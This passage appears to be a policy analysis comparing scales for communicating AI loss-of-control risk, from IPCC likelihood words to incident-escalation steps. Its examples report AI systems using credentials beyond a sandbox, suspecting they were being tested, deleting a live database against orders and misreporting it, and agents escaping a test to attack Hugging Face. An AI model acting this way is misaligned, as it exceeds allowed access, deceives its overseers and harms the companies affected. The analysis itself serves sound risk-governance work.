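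The change from "very low" to "low" may reflect a rise in risk, since the newer model is more capable. But the pilot report concerned sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe, which is a narrower event than unsafe high-stakes behaviour. To compare the ratings, a reader needs to know what event each word refers to, over what period, and what range of probabilities it covers. A reader also can't tell from the word alone whether "low" describes only the chance of harm or, like a Torino level, both the chance and the size of the harm.

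Anthropic's measurements are easier to compare than its ratings. When its testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These are percentages of test scenarios, not probabilities of disaster. A reason to discount them is that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

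The rating also covers one model at one time. Hubinger, who works for the same company, said in September that existing models carried a low risk but put the risk over the coming decade at more than 10%. These statements are consistent because they cover different periods, but someone who sees "low" and "more than 10%" from one company within a few months could easily think they conflict.

### A fixed table of words

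The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids some of this confusion because its probability words have fixed meanings. It gave its authors the full list in 2010.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
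| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers still misjudge these words, as Budescu's experiments showed, but anyone can look up the probability range each word stands for. If a finding moves from "likely" in one report to "very likely" in the next, readers can see how much the range changed.

The panel also rates its confidence in each finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. It normally attaches a likelihood word only to findings in which it has high confidence.

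By that rule, Bengio and colleagues were right to give no likelihood for loss of control. The evidence is thin and the experts disagree, so the climate panel would probably have written only "low confidence." But a report can still describe how widely opinions differ when confidence in a probability is low. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range conveys the same disagreement as "varies greatly," and readers can compare it with the range in the next survey.

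### Six colours

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) wanted a scale that would work without a reliable probability. Their *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* adapts the Torino Scale to cover every danger that might end humanity. Each of its six colours stands for a range of probabilities and an amount of prevention, with the amounts taken from an earlier list by Tonn and Steifel.

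| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Prevention needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | An asteroid like the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | An extinction-level volcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Nuclear war that causes extinction |
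| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Failure to control AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | A world war about to begin |

Most of the bands span a factor of 100. Turchin and Denkenberger defend this width by arguing that estimates of such risks are seldom accurate to better than a factor of ten or a hundred, and that prevention rarely depends on the exact number. For example, they think people would respond in nearly the same way to an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting as to one with a 25% chance.

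Even when nobody can estimate a danger's probability, specialists can still agree on a colour based on what they know about its scope and severity. The pair use AI as their example because experts' estimates ranged from "impossible" to "inevitable," and they coloured it red.

This lets people rank dangers without implying more precision than they have, and small revisions rarely change a danger's colour. When AIRO's estimate for 2050 fell from 6% to under 5% in September 2026, its band would have stayed the same. But a colour that rests on agreement is also hard to change when there is good reason to, because the scale has no rule for what evidence would turn red into orange. The scale also makes some disputes look smaller than they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and concerned experts put it at 20%.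 These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160 but fall into neighbouring colours, orange and red.

The actions are a further problem, because anyone who accepts "red" for AI also accepts rationing and population control as the proportionate response. A person who is worried about AI but opposes those measures might well choose a lower colour to avoid endorsing them. By contrast, astronomers named the people who should pay attention at each Torino level and mostly left them to decide what to do.

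### Levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took its method from intelligence agencies, which keep lists of signs that an attack may be coming. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven warning signs for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by accident, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. They call a sign an *indicator* while it is theoretical and an *indication* once somebody has documented it, and the indications determine the warning level.

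| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, white | No indications anywhere |
| 1, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, orange | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
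| 5, black | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level, but readers can try to infer it from their examples. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also class this kind of behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, along with the concealment and measurable harm in this case, meet criteria for Level 4. The list of Level 4 criteria ends in "and/or," so readers cannot tell whether one is enough or all must hold.

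The institute modelled the levels partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, which rate how likely an attack is. The security services can therefore raise the terrorism level before anything happens and lower it when a plot collapses. The AI levels instead rate what has already occurred and include no probabilities, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority.

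Stix and colleagues sort loss of control by its consequences. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 relevant scenarios, and kept the 12 for which they could estimate the economic damage. They call the mildest cases *deviation*. Loss of control is *bounded* if it causes more than about $1.4 billion of damage but people can still contain it, and *strict* in cases such as human extinction. The dollar figure is an American threshold, adjusted for inflation, for when a cyberattack counts as a national-level event. They did this partly to prevent false alarms, since people now use the word "control" for everything from a chatbot that cheats on a test to the end of humanity.

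The chart plots each scenario by its severity and by how hard it would be to stop, but for lack of data it uses the same dollar estimate for both, so it effectively has only one dimension. An AI that had escaped permanently but had so far caused no costly damage would rank as a "deviation".

### Escalate, alert or discard

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask which incidents need an international response. They borrowed rules from public health, finance and aviation, and put an incident through these steps:

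1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
2. Does existing law exclude it, as it may exclude military uses? If so, discard it.
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has yet been hurt.
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, judge them together.
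5. What kind of harm has it done, and has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it need several countries?
7. Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere? If so, send an alert.

Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation. The immediate trigger in step 3 copies the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the trigger is immediate because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the first failure to the harm. The developer sees the failure but not what follows, and has the least incentive to report it.

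The team tried the steps on ten cases, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. The results are encouraging for sudden, severe incidents, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI, but less so for diffuse harm. The team escalated a case about the psychological effects of chatbots by adding up many users' experiences, although no single category of harm had reached level 4. The same people wrote the steps, chose the cases and judged the outcomes, so the test does not show whether officials in two countries would reach the same decision under pressure.

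### A forecast and a break-in

The Torino Scale and the six colours rate forecasts, while the steps for incidents rate events that have already happened, as hurricane categories do. We can see the effect of this difference by applying the scales to one forecast and one past event.

The forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The event is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation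 was scoring them.

| Scale | 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's words | "Extremely unlikely," or no word at all | Not rated |
| Six colours | Yellow, orange or red | No new colour |
| Levels for loss of control | Not rated | Level 2 or 4 |
| Degrees of loss of control | "Bounded," whatever the probability | "Deviation," unless it cost over $1.4 billion |
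| Steps for incidents | Not rated | Escalate or alert |

On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, the panel's 2% forecast could be orange, yellow or red. The 2% falls in the orange band, as would the total of about 8% if the yearly risk stayed constant for a century. But the bands refer to extinction, and the panel's question was about a smaller disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger give a natural pandemic a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century and colour it yellow, so a 2% chance of the same toll should be no worse than yellow. Yet they colour AI itself red. The responses matched to these colours range from something like a carbon tax to rationing.

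The break-in is the hardest incident to place on the scale. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in tests, and the break-in began in a test but reached a real company, Hugging Face. As a single incident, it fits Level 2. But the agents coordinated to get round human control, broke into systems they had no permission to use, and pursued a goal that nobody had set them. That matches three of the seven indicators, and matching three is a criterion for Level 4. If one criterion is enough, the deleted database had already put the world at Level 4 in 2025, and an attack by 700 agents on another company would not have changed the rating.

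The steps for incidents give a clearer answer if losing control of 1,200 agents during a test counts as a developer losing control. Governments should then have heard at once, before the damage was known. Gomez and colleagues leave this uncertain, because one of their ten cases, filed under loss of control, led only to an alert. In that case, a coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work. The loss of the 1,200 agents gives more reason to escalate, because a known developer's containment had failed. California's law is narrower. As Gomez and colleagues read it, a break-in that injured nobody and damaged no property would count as a critical incident only if the agents had used deception to subvert their developer's controls.

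Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, which clearly happened. Bengio and colleagues' definition would exclude the break-in unless regaining control had been extremely costly or impossible.

Colours would make the conflict between scales more confusing to the public. "AI is at red" could mean a chance of extinction above 10% on one scale and a cluster of documented incidents on another. People who know the Torino Scale would take red to mean a nearly certain asteroid collision.

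Each kind of scale also leaves out changes that the other can show. The experts gave their 2% estimate in May and June, before the break-in. The colours and the climate panel's words would reflect the break-in only if the experts then changed their estimate. The levels and steps for incidents would not reflect a change in the estimate, so if further study led the experts to halve it, the level would stay the same.

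The levels also have no rule for coming down. An asteroid's rating returns to 0 when observations rule out an impact, but a documented incident stays on record, and the criteria have no cutoff for old incidents. Gomez and colleagues at least limit the search for related incidents to a fixed period. Without a similar limit, a level that rose after a summer with many incidents could never fall, no matter how well developers repaired their safeguards.
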